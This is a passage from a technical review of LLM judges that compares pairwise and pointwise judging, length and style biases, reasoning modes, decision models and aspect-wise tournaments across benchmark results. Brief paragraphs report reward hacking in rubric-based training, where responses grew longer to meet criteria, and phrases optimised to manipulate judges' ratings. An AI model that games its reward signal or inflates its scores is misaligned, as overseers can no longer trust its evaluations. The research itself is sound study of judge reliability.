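| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

On the deceptive pairs, GPT-3.5 picked the better response less often than chance when it saw both, so something in the worse response must have misled it. PRePair raised accuracy on these pairs by an average of 11 points across six judges. The paper's headline gain of 24% is relative to each judge's starting accuracy. The weakest judges gained the most, and GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. On ordinary pairs, PRePair ranged from slightly better than plain comparison to three points worse.

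Separate scoring did poorly on ordinary pairs partly because the judges gave whole-number scores, which produced ties. Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted scores instead on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, and comparison still led separate scoring by 4 to 12 points.

In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 chose differently when it first analysed a response on its own. The instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. Response A lists many applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, while B describes one robot vacuum cleaner. The human verdict favoured B. When GPT-3.5 was asked to explain and then choose, it picked A for its breadth. When it analysed A alone, it noted that the instruction called for a single example, and then chose B.

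The benefit seems to come from explaining each response without seeing the other. In a control condition, the judge wrote separate explanations in the same format but could see both responses. GPT-3.5 scored 37.6% in this condition, against 54.2% with PRePair, and GPT-4o-mini scored 68.7%, against 78.1%. Writing criteria for the particular instruction before comparing the responses also helped GPT-3.5. It scored 53.9% this way, almost as much as with PRePair, and 58.3% with the two methods combined.

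However, judges sometimes identify the flaw but give it too little weight. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong choice and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the chosen response.

PRePair needs three calls to judge a single pair, but its analyses can be reused. A knockout of 16 candidates would take 31 calls (16 analyses and 15 matches), compared with 15 for an ordinary knockout.

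### Length and style in the judges of 2026

Most of those judges are now old. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured length bias in fifteen models, including several much stronger than those. The researchers built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, and each set had exactly five fully correct answers. Some answers had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no information. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how many of the five correct answers ended up in its top five. A random ranking would put 17% of them there on average.

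| Judge | Estimated taste for elaboration | Correct answers in the top five | After correcting for elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |

The bias was strong in cheap judges and did no visible harm in the strongest ones, although Sonnet still leaned towards elaborate answers. A slight bias in the strongest judges could easily have gone unnoticed, because each judged only one to three sets and the correct answers were clearly better than the rest.

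GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content, but it marked down obvious filler, so the cheap judges were not responding to length alone. This may explain why *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no correlation between length differences and verdicts on MT-Bench. None of the 21 judges it tested, including GPT-4o-mini, showed a correlation above about 0.01. The MT-Bench pairs differed in many ways besides length, so a low correlation does not rule out a preference for the more elaborate of two answers with the same content.

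The direction of the bias also varies between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges favoured answers expanded with filler, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter version. All five preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut short.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. All five tended to turn against the better response when it was padded, whereas GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 had favored padded responses in the 2023 padding test. But emotional tone and invented citations swayed the newer models about as much as they had swayed the judges of 2024. On questions with definite answers, padding and changes of tone together cut the five models' accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the altered responses and may have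 made some of them less clear as well as more emotional. If so, a changed verdict could be reasonable.

The judges in that study only compared pairs, so it cannot show whether they would have been harder to mislead if they had scored each response separately. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested both protocols on models that judge recorded speech. In comparisons, the judges chose speech with richer content 57% to 85% of the time, although their separate scores showed no consistent advantage for it. Gemini's separate scores did not differ significantly with loudness, but in comparisons the louder version won and the quieter one lost. For speech, at least, comparison brings out preferences that separate scores barely show. Some of these preferences may be legitimate, since richer content can be better.

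### Why verdicts alone cannot separate quality from taste

An obvious remedy is to estimate the judge's taste for elaboration from its verdicts and subtract it. Xu and colleagues prove that the verdicts don't contain enough information for this. They extend the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + c\,(x_A - x_B) + \kappa\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a response's quality, $x$ is 1 if the response is elaborate and 0 if it is plain, $c$ is the judge's preference for elaboration, and $\kappa$ is the judge's position bias.

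Suppose A is plain with a quality of 2, B is elaborate with a quality of 1, and $c$ is 1.5. Ignoring position, the sum in the brackets is 2 − 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, so A wins 38% of the time. Now suppose the judge doesn't favor elaboration, so $c$ is 0, and B's quality is 2.5. The sum is still −0.5, and A still wins 38% of the time. Raising the quality of every elaborate response by 1.5 and setting $c$ to 0 leaves all the predicted verdicts unchanged, so we can't distinguish the two cases however many comparisons we collect. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the largest with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, the data gave exactly no information about how much of the elaborate responses' success was due to quality and how much to the judge's preference for elaboration.

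Position bias is different, since verdicts on both orders of a pair do reveal it.

A correction for elaboration therefore depends on an assumption, usually that elaborate responses are no better on average. The 30-answer sets were designed to make this true, which is why the correction helped Llama so much. It was false for SummEval's news summaries, where people rated longer summaries higher. After correcting for length, the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

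Human labels can show whether the assumption holds. Xu and colleagues tested a rule that applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, the rule never applied the correction where it would do harm, in 6,000 trials at each sample size. But even with 40 trusted comparisons, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where elaboration was misleading.

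Another solution is to write the same content in a plain and an elaborate version and have the judge compare them. The quality terms then cancel, so researchers can measure $c$ directly from the verdicts. This works in tests of the judge, where researchers control the wording, but ordinary best-of-N candidates don't come in matched versions.

Separate scores have the same problem. If a judge's score is the response's quality plus a bonus for elaboration, we cannot tell from the scores alone how large the bonus is.

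### Separate scores can be inflated too

Scoring each response separately against a list of criteria can reward length, because a longer response has more chances to satisfy each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training as they met more of the criteria that require something to be present. Criteria that require something to be absent showed almost no relationship with length. The study did not establish that the criteria caused the growth. The extra claims in the longer responses also created more opportunities for factual errors.

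However, a correlation between length and score does not prove bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But three sets of answers averaging about 520 characters scored no better overall than three sets averaging about 230 (0.868 to 0.875). Within a question, the longer answers tended to cover more of the criteria, and the judges apparently rewarded that coverage. Padding that adds no content may not raise scores. The scoring system in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) did not raise its scores for meaningless additions and generally lowered them for duplicated text.

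Some biases appear under both protocols. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that most pairwise judges favoured English answers over answers in other languages when the question was in English. They also cite earlier studies in which judges scoring answers separately gave lower scores for less widely used languages.

Comparison can also make a judge harder to mislead when text is written specifically to fool it. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) tested phrases optimised to raise a response's rating and found that judges were easier to manipulate when they scored each response separately than when they compared responses. Comparing each pair in both orders explained little of the difference, since comparisons were almost as resistant when the altered text always came first.

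## Selecting with and without reasoning

Many current models let a developer switch reasoning on or off, which allows a fairly clean test of its effect because the model, instructions and candidates can stay the same. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) ran this test with GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The judges had to reply with only a verdict and a probability, or only a score, so any reasoning came before the reply.

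| Test | Judge's task | GPT-5.6, off | GPT-5.6, on | Qwen3.5-4B, off | Qwen3.5-4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Choose between two | 84.4% | 93.1% | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar | Choose between two | 87.8% | 89.6% | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | Choose among four | 82.7% | 87.8% | 72.3% | 85.0% |
| PPE | Score sixteen one by one | 74.4% | 91.2% | – | – |

JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on hard questions in logic, mathematics, programming and academic subjects. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has sixteen responses to each prompt. The PPE figures here cover 180 prompts with a single correct answer, on which a random pick would be right 41% of the time.

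With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 made fewer than half as many mistakes on JudgeBench and about 30% fewer on RewardBench 2. Qwen gained 12.7 points on RewardBench 2, which put it slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 with reasoning off. Qwen's reasoning was limited to 4,000 tokens, and on 63% of the JudgeBench pairs it reached the limit and had to give a verdict before it had finished reasoning. A higher limit might have helped it further.

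GPT-5.6's largest gain, 16.8 points, came in pointwise scoring, so reasoning can help even when the judge sees only one response at a time. Reasoning did not help mainly by breaking ties, since an average of 3.7 of the sixteen responses shared the top score without reasoning and 3.0 with it. The gains are not strictly comparable across tests, because the tests use different questions and a choice among sixteen responses leaves more room for mistakes. But nothing in GPT-5.6's results suggests that reasoning helps more when a judge compares responses than when it scores them separately.

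The pointwise gain depended on the scale. In an earlier run with scores from 1 to 6, GPT-5.6 with reasoning chose correctly on 57.9% of prompts across all five PPE subject areas, compared with 47.5% for a random pick. Typically, more than twelve of the sixteen responses tied for the top score. With scores from 1 to 100 and an instruction to use the whole range, the same judge was correct on 87.7% of prompts.

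Reasoning also reduced position bias in judges that compare responses. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 changed its verdict on 9.7% of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the responses was swapped, compared with 1.4% with reasoning.

### Questions the judge has to work out

The gains from reasoning varied by subject. Within PPE, GPT-5.6's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 94.5% in mathematics and from 61.6% to 87.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It rose by only 2.6 points on prompts that test whether a response follows formatting instructions, and fell by 4.7 points on short programs, though each area had 60 prompts, so the drop amounts to about three prompts. Subramanian also compared the judges' scores with human ratings of how helpful 300 responses were. The correlation for GPT-5.6 was 0.43 both with and without reasoning.

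To build *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times each, and kept the questions that it answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. Each pair has a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Because one model wrote both, they are similar in style, and the judge has few clues apart from correctness. This helps explain why reasoning affects scores on the benchmark so strongly. Of the 350 pairs, 154 are on academic knowledge, 98 on logic, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

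Some of the logic questions are puzzles in which a few people live in a row of houses and a list of clues determines who owns what. Two solutions can both read smoothly but name different owners, so a judge can't tell from the writing which is right. It has to work through the clues, or at least check one of the solutions against them.

This makes judging a pair similar to answering the question. When Tan and colleagues had four models answer the questions themselves, three of them scored within about two points of their judging scores overall. GPT-4o, for instance, solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The gaps were larger within subjects. GPT-4o judged 75.0% of the mathematics pairs correctly but solved 58.9% of the questions, while in programming it judged 59.5% correctly and solved 73.8%.

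Tan and colleagues also ran OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. The model is old, but few studies vary the amount of reasoning in this way.

| o3-mini's effort | Knowledge | Logic | Mathematics | Programming | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Medium | 62.3% | 86.7% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 76.6% |
| High | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

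Reasoning helped most with logic and programming. It helped little with knowledge questions, probably because thinking for longer does not supply a fact the model never learned. The scoring was stricter than Subramanian's, which averaged the probabilities from the two orders. Here, a judge had to favour the right answer in both orders, or in one order with a tie in the other.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division as one between verdicts a judge can read directly from the text and verdicts it has to derive. The paper compares GPT-6 Astra, reasoning at low effort, with Jev, a model that returns a choice without writing anything.

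| Skill | Jev | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of chat responses | 86.1% | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 96.5% | 94.5% | +2.0 |
| Agreement with supplied evidence | 87.3% | 88.4% | −1.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 68.4% | 95.9% | −27.6 |

Jev also trailed by 14.3 points in mathematics, 12.9 in code and 7.0 in expert knowledge. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so these gaps give only a rough idea of how much reasoning helps. But the pattern also appears within code alone. Both judges were right at least 99% of the time on pairs where one program has a bug visible in the text, while Jev was 21.4 points behind on contest programs, where the judge has to trace what the code does.

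Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found the pattern when comparing each model with and without reasoning. They tested three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench. Reasoning helped mainly in mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes made the judgments worse. In the failures they examined, the judge had widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations.

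### Reasoning compared with a better prompt

A developer who wants to avoid the extra computation that reasoning requires can try improving the prompt instead. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on RewardBench, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and showing every pair of responses in both orders. The results below are for the 4-billion-parameter model. The averages weight the four categories equally, and the last column gives computation relative to the plain prompt.

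| Setup | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Written criteria | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
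| Reasoning switched on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Combining several verdicts made without reasoning tripled the computation but improved accuracy by less than a point, so reasoning did not help simply by using more computation. Reasoning also rarely turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. On the reasoning tasks, which cover mathematics and code, the judge was right only when it reasoned on 16.6% of items and right only when it did not on 1.7%. On ordinary chat the two shares were 2.7% and 1.8%, so a developer would gain little from the extra computation there.

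Safety is the exception, where written criteria beat reasoning by 7.6 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and by 12.8 points with the 1.7-billion one. The researchers wrote separate criteria for each part of the benchmark, and those for safety define a proper refusal and warn against refusing harmless requests. These are matters of policy, which a judge can't deduce through more reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues report no results for written criteria and reasoning together, although the two helped in different categories. The smallest model gained from neither on the harder items, and it stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety even with reasoning.

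How much reasoning adds depends on the measure used. Jayarao and colleagues found that it increased total computation, including reading the prompt, by about 80%. Zhang and colleagues found that it used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens, depending on the data. At the list prices Subramanian assumed, reasoning roughly doubled GPT-5.6's cost on JudgeBench, from $3.29 to $6.76 per thousand judgments.

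Older evidence on written explanations is much less favourable. Wang and colleagues tested 40 combinations of model, dataset and scoring prompt, using the probability-weighted mean score, and the judge did better without an explanation in 30 of them. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.7% to 79.3% on RewardBench without explanations. Pairwise judges, however, mostly did better with explanations. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench without them.

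These results are compatible with Subramanian's. The earlier judges wrote an explanation because the prompt asked for one, whereas GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 were trained with rewards for reasoning to a correct answer. The earlier tests also contained fewer questions that a judge has to solve. When a pointwise judge writes an explanation, its probabilities are less spread out, so it loses information, and only good reasoning makes up for the loss. Feng and colleagues also found that the effect varies with the judge. When they removed the explanation from pairwise judging, most judges became less consistent on easy sets of responses. On hard sets, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B got much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed about the same or improved slightly.

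### Judges that write no text

The best case against reasoning comes from decision models, which read some text and a question with fixed possible answers, and return a probability for each answer in a single pass through the network. They write nothing, so there is no deliberation in the sense used here. TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026, and other companies soon followed. Subramanian tested 14 decision models, asking for judgments in three ways.

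In direct choice, the model sees all the candidates and gives the probability that each is the best. The system averages these probabilities across two orderings of the candidates.

The checklist is pointwise. The model reads one response and answers six general yes/no questions, on matters such as whether every factual claim is correct and whether the response covers the whole request. It then answers three to six questions specific to the prompt, which Claude Haiku 5.5 writes in advance with instructions not to solve the problem. If $p_i$ is the probability of "yes" on question $i$, the score over $m$ questions is

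$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

This formula penalizes a clear failure more than a plain average would. If one response gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and another gets 0.6 three times, their plain averages are almost equal, but their scores are −0.07 and 0.41. Completeness and focus can't easily make up for a final answer that is almost certainly wrong.

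The reference check is also pointwise. GPT-5.6, with reasoning on, writes one short answer to the prompt, and the decision model checks whether each response's final answer matches this one.

| Judge | JudgeBench: choice | JudgeBench: checklist | JudgeBench: reference | RewardBench 2: choice | RewardBench 2: checklist | RewardBench 2: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 80.6% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 84.7% | 81.8% |
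| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 84.3% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 81.0% | 79.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 79.1% | 91.4% | 81.7% | 83.0% | 75.4% |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 70.0% | 72.3% | 91.4% | 64.3% | 77.3% | 74.1% |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 68.3% | 88.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning off | 84.4% | – | – | 82.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning on | 93.1% | – | – | 87.8% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning on | 94.7% | – | – | 88.5% | – | – |

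On a sample of 300 RewardBench 2 prompts, DReX-Max came within 1.5 points of Opus by choosing directly, without writing any text. On all 1,763 prompts outside the Ties domain, DReX-Max scored 84.7% and d1-ultra 87.5%. The Skywork scalar model, which also writes no text, scored about 89% on the same five domains. Models can evidently score well on this benchmark with or without reasoning.

Li and colleagues also found close scores on a sample of 100 RewardBench 2 prompts, where a Skywork scalar model scored 79%, GPT-6 Astra 75% and an earlier version of Jev 73%. The sample is too small to rank the three models.

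On JudgeBench, by contrast, the best decision model scored 84.6% by direct choice, level with GPT-5.6 without reasoning and about ten points behind Opus. To test whether small size or lack of reasoning limits decision models on hard questions, Subramanian compared Kev-4B with Qwen3.5-4B, which comes from the same 4-billion-parameter base model. Qwen without reasoning scored about the same as Kev-4B's checklist on four of five benchmarks, but with reasoning it scored 15.7 points higher on JudgeBench. Most of Kev-4B's deficit there is therefore due to the lack of reasoning. Qwen took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

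### One reference answer for all the candidates

On JudgeBench, giving the decision models a reference answer closed most of the gap between them and the two reasoning judges. Eleven of the 14 models then scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, statistically indistinguishable from both judges. Kev-4B's score rose by more than 21 points. When choosing among 16 PPE candidates, all 14 models picked a correct response on 87.2% to 92.8% of the single-answer prompts, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

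The judgments still relied on reasoning, but GPT-5.6 did it when it wrote the reference, without seeing any of the candidates. The decision model only had to check whether a candidate's answer matched the reference. The scores are close to GPT-5.6's own, which suggests that the quality of the reference mattered more than the choice of decision model.

The method saves money because every candidate shares the same reference. Choosing among sixteen responses cost half a cent per prompt with Jev and a reference, compared with 8.3 cents when GPT-5.6 reasoned about each response and 13.1 cents when Opus did. However, if GPT-5.6 has already answered the question, a system that needs only the final answer could return that answer and skip the selection. The method makes more sense when the user needs a full worked response, or when a developer wants to reward a model in training for reaching the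 right answer.

A reference can also correct a judge's bias toward elaborate answers. On RM-Bench, which gives the same content in plainer and more elaborate styles, Jev without a reference was 12.9 points less accurate when the wrong response was the more elaborate one. With a reference, the difference was 0.1 points, presumably because style doesn't affect whether two final answers agree.

Comparing responses with a reference answer fails where there is no single answer to match. On RewardBench 2, the reference did worse than the checklist for 11 of the 14 models. Kev-4B's accuracy fell to 28% on precise instruction following, barely above a random pick, because a response can agree with the reference and still break a rule, such as one about which letters it may use. On Focus, where the wrong responses answer a slightly different question, Kev-4B scored 70% with a reference and 93% when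 it chose directly.

### Checklists help the weaker models

Among the weaker models, the checklist raised the accuracy of four by 8 to 17 points on LLMBar and of four by 11 to 14 points on RewardBench 2. Among the five strongest models, the only significant improvement was pplx-decider's gain of 6.9 points on RM-Bench. The checklist lowered the RewardBench 2 scores of the three models that were best at choosing, but the drops were not statistically significant.

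With the checklist, the model no longer sees the candidates together, as it does in direct choice, and it judges them by named aspects. For Kev-4B, Subramanian reports intermediate versions that help separate the effects of these two changes.

| Question put to Kev-4B | Responses seen at once | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which response is best? | All | 66.6% | 71.8% | 57.3% |
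| Is this a good response? | One | 69.1% | 78.5% | 65.3% |
| Six general checks | One | 67.1% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| General and specific checks | One | 68.3% | 81.1% | 71.0% |

The checklist raised Kev-4B's score by 9.3 points on LLMBar and 13.7 on RewardBench 2. Asking a single yes/no question about each response instead raised it by 6.7 and 8.0 points. More than half of the checklist's benefit therefore came from no longer asking a weak judge to compare responses. The specific checks added to the gain on RewardBench 2, while the six general checks alone did worse than the single question.

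A checklist may be more useful alongside an overall judgment than as a replacement for it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge on RewardBench 2. The judge reached 77.0 using criteria specific to each prompt, 80.0 using an overall score, and 84.7 using the two combined. Some of that gain could come from breaking ties, since responses are less likely to tie on the sum of two scores than on either score alone.

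Writing the specific questions for the checklists cost 16 cents per thousand prompts, and extra questions to a decision model add little cost once it has processed the text. But with Kev-4B, the whole procedure cost about as much as asking Haiku directly. Haiku scored higher on RewardBench 2 (76.2%) and lower on LLMBar (74.2%).

### Reasoning only when the judge is unsure

If reasoning helps on only some prompts, a system can start with a judge that doesn't reason and call a reasoning judge only for the doubtful cases. This requires the first judge's probabilities to be accurate, which is usually measured by calibration error, the average gap between the probability a judge gives its verdicts and the share of them that are right. A judge that is right 80% of the time when it gives 90% is off by 0.1. Jev's error was 0.019, the lowest of any judge in Subramanian's study. GPT-5.6 had 0.075 without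 reasoning and 0.038 with it, and Opus had 0.087, though the reasoning judges' figures come from fewer benchmarks.

On LLMBar, Jev passed 10% of the pairs to Opus and reached 90.7% accuracy at 15% of the cost of using Opus alone, which scored 91.7%. On JudgeBench, it had to pass 60% of the pairs to Opus to reach 92.3%, 2.1 points below Opus alone. On RewardBench 2, Jev used a confidence threshold chosen on a small development set and sent nothing to Opus, so accuracy stayed at 82.0%, while Opus would have scored 90.5%. A developer therefore needs labelled examples from the actual task to set the threshold.

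Li and colleagues had more success with a similar system. It sent 31% of 1,610 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench to GPT-6 Astra, and it was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. Jev's confidence was a fairly good guide to which pairs needed reasoning. When Jev was at least 90% sure, the two judges were about equally accurate (94.7% and 94.4%). Its confidence was less reliable when a response's style was misleading, because Jev could then be confident and wrong.

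### What the judge reasons about

A judge with reasoning switched on is free to decide what to think about. It might solve the problem from scratch and look for the response that agrees, check each response line by line, look for the point where two responses diverge, or go through a list of aspects. Subramanian gave every judge the same instructions with and without reasoning, which were to put correctness first, then obedience to the request, then helpfulness. But nothing made a judge work through these aspects one at a time, and it's impossible to tell from accuracy figures whether it did.

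For questions with one right answer, much of the benefit of reasoning seems to come from solving the problem. Giving the judge a reference answer written by a model that saw no candidates raised JudgeBench accuracy almost as much as having the judge reason about the candidates. An early experiment by Tan and colleagues also gives some support. GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench when it named the better response immediately, and 56.6% when prompted to answer the question itself and then analyse both responses. But this prompt changed both whether the judge wrote out its reasoning and what it reasoned about, and GPT-4o did slightly worse with it on the programming pairs.

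For open-ended requests, where there is nothing to solve, the content of the reasoning may matter more. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) comes closer to testing this by measuring separately what the breadth and depth of a judge's reasoning contribute in different domains. A direct test would keep the length of the reasoning about equal and change only the instructions, telling one judge to solve the problem, another to compare the candidates freely, and a third to compare them aspect by aspect.

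## Comparing two solutions one aspect at a time

A judge told to weigh several aspects may still base its verdict on one of them. To prevent this, a developer can ask about each aspect in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges criteria separately to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for the others. Psychologists have known of this effect in human ratings since 1920.

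### Yes/no votes on each aspect

In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) judged candidates pointwise, with each call asking for a yes/no verdict on one aspect of one candidate, such as mathematical correctness or factual accuracy. The candidate with the most approvals wins. They wrote 20 of these checks, which differ in the aspect, the judge model (Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o-mini) and the method, such as going through the solution step by step. For each subject area, they kept the checks that worked best on a separate set of questions.

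In one example, five checks assess a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and three of them find the mistake. The fourth gives its verdict without any reasoning. The fifth looks only at unit conversions, and since the problem has no units, it finds nothing wrong.

Eight models each wrote sixteen candidate solutions per question on four benchmarks, giving 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Voting by aspect did better than both majority voting and a scalar reward model in 18 combinations and tied for first in five more. When selecting from Gemini 1.5 Flash's solutions to 300 competition problems, it was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the reward model and 59.0% for majority voting.

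Some of this benefit could come from the number of votes rather than the variety of checks. To test this, Lifshitz and colleagues repeated the single best check as many times as there were checks in the full set. The varied checks did better in seven of eight comparisons, but only by 1.2 points on average on one benchmark and 1.5 on the other.

### A knockout decided by aspects

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, turned these checks into comparisons. Their method works as follows.

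1. A model writes eight candidate solutions, and the system draws them into four matches.
2. In each match, five judges read both solutions. They are the same language model with five different instructions, each about one aspect.
3. Each judge sees the pair in both orders and answers A, B or no preference. If the two orders produce different winners, the system assigns that judge's vote at random.
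4. The solution with more votes goes on to the next round. Abstentions count for neither side, and a random draw settles a tied vote.
5. The four winners play two more matches, and the winners of those meet in the final.

The seven matches take 70 calls, since each match uses five judges and two orders of the solutions. For mathematics, the five instructions cover units, overall quality and clarity, calculation errors, domain knowledge, and edge cases. The instructions differ slightly for the other subjects. Guan and Du don't describe how they chose the instructions.

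One example is a seating problem from the HMMT. The task is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20. Rotations and reflections count as different arrangements.

The 7 can only be next to 1 and 2, because 3 × 7 is already 21. With the 7 in a fixed seat, there are two ways to place the 1 and the 2. The 3, 4, 5 and 6 fill the other four seats, which form a row. The 6 cannot be next to the 4 or the 5, so it has to be at one end of the row with the 3 next to it, which leaves four possible orders. That makes 2 × 4 = 8 arrangements. The 7 can take any of the seven seats, so the answer is 7 × 8 = 56.

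Solution A stops at 8, while solution B multiplies by seven and gets 56. Four of the five judges preferred B, and the judge for units abstained. Guan and Du argue that a judge could easily miss A's counting error when reading A alone, but the error stands out next to B. This supports comparing solutions, but has little to do with judging one aspect at a time. All four judges that voted for B noticed the same error, although their instructions named four different things to look for.

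The vote matters more in a geometry problem from the AIME. The wrong solution squares a ratio that should not be squared. Three judges preferred the correct solution and the units judge abstained again, but the edge-case judge accepted the squared ratio. The correct solution won by three votes to one, whereas a system that relied on the edge-case judge alone would have eliminated it.

### Results in five domains

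Guan and Du tested the method on 150 AIME problems, 93 HMMT problems and 300 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard academic questions. They added two chess tasks with 300 problems each. In chess validity, the model reads the moves of a game and has to complete the last one legally. In chess optimality, it suggests a move for White, and the chess engine Stockfish scores the resulting position in pawns.

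Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions. Smaller models judged them, with Gemini 2.5 Flash judging Gemini's solutions and GPT-5-mini judging the rest. The tournament came first in 14 of the 15 combinations of generator and task, ahead of majority voting, a Skywork scalar reward model and yes/no votes on the same aspects. The exception was Gemini on chess validity, where majority voting got one more problem right.

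The leads over yes/no votes are mostly modest. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, they range from 1.3 to 8.0 points on the four tasks with definite answers. In seven of the ten combinations for these two generators, including chess optimality, the lead is statistically distinguishable from zero. The HMMT leads are not distinguishable from zero, since they amount to four problems with Gemini and three with GPT-5.2. When Guan and Du repeated GPT-5.2's HMMT tournament with five random draws, the tournament averaged 38.1%, and its lead over yes/no votes shrank from 3.2 points to 1.5.

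The chess optimality score calls for caution because a position with a forced checkmate counts as 100 pawns. One extra checkmate raises the average over 300 problems by a third of a pawn, which is more than most of the differences between methods. The scores also cannot rank the generators, since the small Qwen model reached 1.22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.17.

A better judge could have improved only slightly on the tournament's results on the mathematics problems. All sixteen candidates from GPT-5.2 were wrong on 57.0% of the HMMT problems, and the tournament passed over a correct candidate on just 1.1%. Judging was much harder on HLE, where the tournament chose a correct answer on 15.3% of the questions and passed over one on 12.7%.

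### Which factor contributes more

The tournament differs from an ordinary pointwise judge in two ways, because it uses aspects and it shows the judge two solutions. To separate them, Guan and Du ran the same knockout with a general judge, which answers only the question of which solution is better. It gave five verdicts per match, each in both orders, so it used as many calls as the five aspect judges. These are the results for GPT-5.2 on the AIME, where majority voting scored 66.0%:

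| | One solution at a time | Two solutions together |
|---|---|---|
| General question | Not tested | 69.3% |
| Five aspects | 78.0% | 82.7% |

Adding aspects to a judge that already compared solutions improved results by 13.3 points, while adding comparison to a judge that already used aspects improved them by 4.7. The next table gives the same differences for the other tasks, calculated before rounding. Chess optimality is measured in pawns and the rest in per cent.

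| Generator and task | Majority voting | General comparison | Aspects, yes/no | Aspects, compared | Gain from aspects | Gain from comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AIME | 66.0 | 69.3 | 78.0 | 82.7 | 13.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 26.9 | 31.2 | 36.6 | 39.8 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
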